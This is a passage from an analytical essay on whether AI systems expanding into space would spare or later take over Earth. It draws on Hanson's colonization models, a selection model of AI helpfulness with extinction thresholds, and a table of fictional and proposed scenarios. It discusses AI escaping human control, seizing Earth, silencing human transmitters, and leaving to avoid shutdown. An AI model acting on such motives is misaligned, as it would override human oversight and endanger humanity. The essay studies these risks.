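In two versions of Hanson's model, colonists shaped by this competition don't launch seeds until growth at home slows down. Hanson took this to mean that such colonists wouldn't leave the Solar System until economic growth had stopped accelerating. So the machines best suited to colonizing other stars would first use the resources nearby, including Earth.

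Hanson claimed only "at least a 5 percent chance" that his model's assumptions would apply well to at least 5% of humanity's descendants. Selection also needs many generations. *Space races* points out that Hanson's colonists have many generations because they make short hops, while probes sent directly over very long distances would have few. An AI that launched every probe from the Sun could choose their traits.

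Lo and Zhao apply selection to people and AIs directly. Their AIs belong to lineages, such as families of models that share the same weights and data centres, so one failure can disable a whole lineage. People help to restore it afterwards. If they favour lineages that have been useful to them, being useful works like insurance, and it can spread even though it slows growth in normal times. If people judge perfectly and give no other rewards, the share of activity that selection devotes to helping them is

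f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)*a*

or zero if this is negative. Here *p* is the chance of a failure in each AI generation, *c* is the fraction of growth that helping costs, and *a* is the AI's own ability to recover divided by the help people can give. With *p* at 2% and *c* at 10%, f* is 20% for an AI that can't recover alone and zero once *a* reaches about 0.2. An AI that had left Earth and could repair itself would be well past that point.

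People could still survive. The share they need is

f_req = (*H* − *g*/*E*) / (*H* + *B*)

where *g* is how fast the human population would grow without AI, *H* and *B* are the harm and benefit of AI activity per unit of exposure, and *E* is the highest exposure people could ever have, however many AIs there were. People eventually die out if f* is below this and the AI population can outgrow them unaided. Suppose *H* and *B* are both 1 and *g* is 0.2. If *E* is also 1, f_req is 0.4, and people die out beside AIs that do nothing for them. If distance keeps *E* down to 0.1, f_req is below zero, and people survive without any help.

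In these terms, a lasting separation needs a limit on exposure that holds no matter how much the machines multiply. Distance alone doesn't provide one if the machines can block the Sun. Lo and Zhao call their thresholds theoretical conditions, not forecasts, since nobody can yet measure most of the quantities. They also show that an AI's departure would remove a safeguard. In their model, AIs that can't recover from failures without people never drive humanity to extinction, because as the human population shrinks, the AI population loses its repairers and shrinks too.

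Under the same model, selection would remove a habit of sparing Earth very slowly if the habit barely reduced growth. When people help all AIs equally, a lineage that gives up 5% of its growth to be helpful shrinks, relative to a selfish one, to about 8% of its former size within 50 AI generations, which could be a single human generation. But if sparing Earth reduced growth by only a billionth per generation, the restrained lineage would take almost 700 million AI generations to fall to half its former relative size. At 50 AI generations per human generation, that is more than 300 million years. Sparing Earth would reduce growth much more in the first years, when Earth was still a large part of everything the machines could reach, so selection would be most dangerous then.

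Selection might even favour machines that stay small. *Too Damned Quiet?* (Kent, 2011) suggests that interstellar predators may have eliminated species that made themselves conspicuous, which would explain why astronomers see no sign of alien life. Some of the survivors would be cautious, and others would have lacked the initiative to travel. An AI that took this possibility seriously might decide not to build a Dyson swarm.

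But Kent adds that even a quiet species might destroy "noisy neighbours" before they attracted a predator. An AI hiding in the asteroid belt would be near humanity's radar and radio transmitters, so the fear that kept it from expanding could also give it a reason to silence Earth. Kent doubts parts of the argument. Attackers would also make themselves conspicuous, and if that deterred them all, noisy species would be safe.

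### Coming back for Earth

An AI that leaves because space has more to offer has only postponed deciding what to do about Earth. If it leaves a gap in its Dyson swarm to let sunlight reach Earth, it could close that gap at any time.

Earth could also become more attractive as expansion slows. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) points out that colonisation can't stay exponential, because every colonist takes up space. Since nothing travels faster than light, the volume an expanding AI can reach grows at most with the cube of time. After 100 years it is growing by about 3% a year, and after 1,000 years by 0.3%. An industry that used to double every year would have to slow to that rate. The new territory would also be hundreds of light-years from the machines that had stayed near the Sun, so an unused planet a few light-minutes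 away would be worth more to them than it had been when growth was fast.

In a 1998 paper, Hanson predicts large quiet regions with vast unused resources behind the frontier, because colonists who fall behind hurry to catch up. But when Wei Dai asked on a mailing list whether those regions might remain relatively untouched, Hanson doubted they would for very long, though he said someone would need to work out a model (*Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, 1998). He also found it plausible, as another participant suggested, that some pioneers would mutate into "squatters" who stayed.

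By 2008 Hanson thought a few colonists who stayed behind would be enough to resettle the regions the frontier had emptied. He compared the frontier to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the tree trunks. If colonists kept back even a tiny fraction of their resources at a few sites, their descendants could develop those sites and then resettle the empty ones nearby. Hanson expected this to turn dead regions into lively ones. Earth could therefore survive the original departure but later lose its protection as machines that had never intended to go far resettled the space around it.

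### What could hold it together

A dominant AI, or a coalition that acted as one, could declare Earth a reserve and keep everyone else out. Its ability to enforce this would depend on timing. Hanson argues that a centre can control its colonists while its own economy is growing fast, because it can send richer and more advanced forces after anyone who disobeys. Once its growth slows and the frontier is far away, its threats no longer work.

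*The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, predicts that future governments will be tempted to ban distant colonies for this reason. It says that one lasting failure could undo all their successes, and that the risk rises with the number of colonies and the distance between them. A reader compared such a ban to North Korea's restrictions on emigration, which thousands of people a year still evaded.

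Guarding Earth would be easier than controlling the galaxy. The guards would only have to watch the approaches to one planet, and they would be near the oldest and probably largest industry. They would still have to succeed every time. A guard strong enough to keep everyone else out could also seize Earth, so the commitment problem would apply to its promise not to, unless it valued the reserve for its own sake.

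Defence might also be easier than attack. Hanson assumes that invading even a moderately developed site takes more resources than the site is worth, since the attackers have to bring everything across interstellar space. This argument is much weaker inside the Solar System, where Mars at its closest is about 700,000 times nearer to Earth than the nearest star beyond the Sun. The advantage also depends on having advanced industry at the site, and people on Earth might have nothing to match an AI's. An attacker could also have the resources for long-range weapons. These would tend to destroy a planet's resources instead of capturing them, so they would be of little use to an AI that wanted metal, but they might suit one that feared a rival being built on Earth.

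Fixed goals would weaken selection, since it can't favour greedier variants if there are none. Hanson admitted that it wasn't clear how much self-copying machines would mutate. An AI can copy its goals exactly and check every copy for errors, so a wish to spare Earth might pass unchanged through millions of generations. Redesign is riskier than copying, because a goal may change when an AI translates it into a new kind of mind. Keeping even one agent's goals modest is hard, and if an AI started out indifferent, fixed goals would keep it that way.

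They would also do nothing about AIs from other lineages, because even many loyal copies can't protect Earth from a stronger AI that never shared their goal. The best case is therefore a single AI or a close coalition that wants Earth to stay habitable, gains control early and passes that goal on unchanged.

### The cases compared

In every case below, the AI needs something from Earth at first, and once that need ends, people have no lasting way to enforce the peace. The cases differ most in what is supposed to keep the peace after that. In the three stories, the machines apparently go somewhere outside ordinary space and leave nothing they would want to come back for. Such a departure deals with rivalry, selection and return, but not replacement. The other scenarios keep the machines within reach of Earth and rely on laws, tastes, shared needs or a lack of motive.

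| Case | What the AI wants | What it needs from Earth | Peace while it depends on people | Peace afterwards | What humans have left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec's space robots | Business success, then growth and self-redesign | Customers and industry at first | Built-in law and human votes | A planetary defence that falls behind | Pensions and a preserved Earth, until a takeover |
| Lovelock's cyborgs | A cool planet | Living things to help cool it | A shared need | Little besides curiosity | A "peaceful retirement", then probably nothing |
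| *Golem XIV* | Understanding | Grid power and a shielding dome | Golem's view that force is senseless, and armed guards | The machines have gone or died | The whole Earth |
| *Her* | Growth and the company of other minds | Computers | Affection | The machines no longer need matter | The whole Earth, without their companions |
| *Crystal Nights* | Children, and the computing power to have them | Processors and a laboratory | Cliff's control of their world | They have their own universe | The whole Earth, minus some processors |
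| The separation equilibrium | Goods that people have no use for | Possibly a great deal at first | Not explained | Different tastes | Earth and a human economy |
| Potapov's exit option | Safety from shutdown | Precision parts, power and laboratories | War would cut off supplies | Fewer reasons to fight | Earth, and the gains from early cooperation |
| Tegmark's three zones | Land for factories and computing | Land | Property rights | The same property rights | Human-only zones and incomes, unless people sell up |
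| Earth for humans, space for AI | Matter and sunlight | Chips and launches at first | People can stop it leaving | An agreement that people can't enforce | Earth, with guaranteed daylight |
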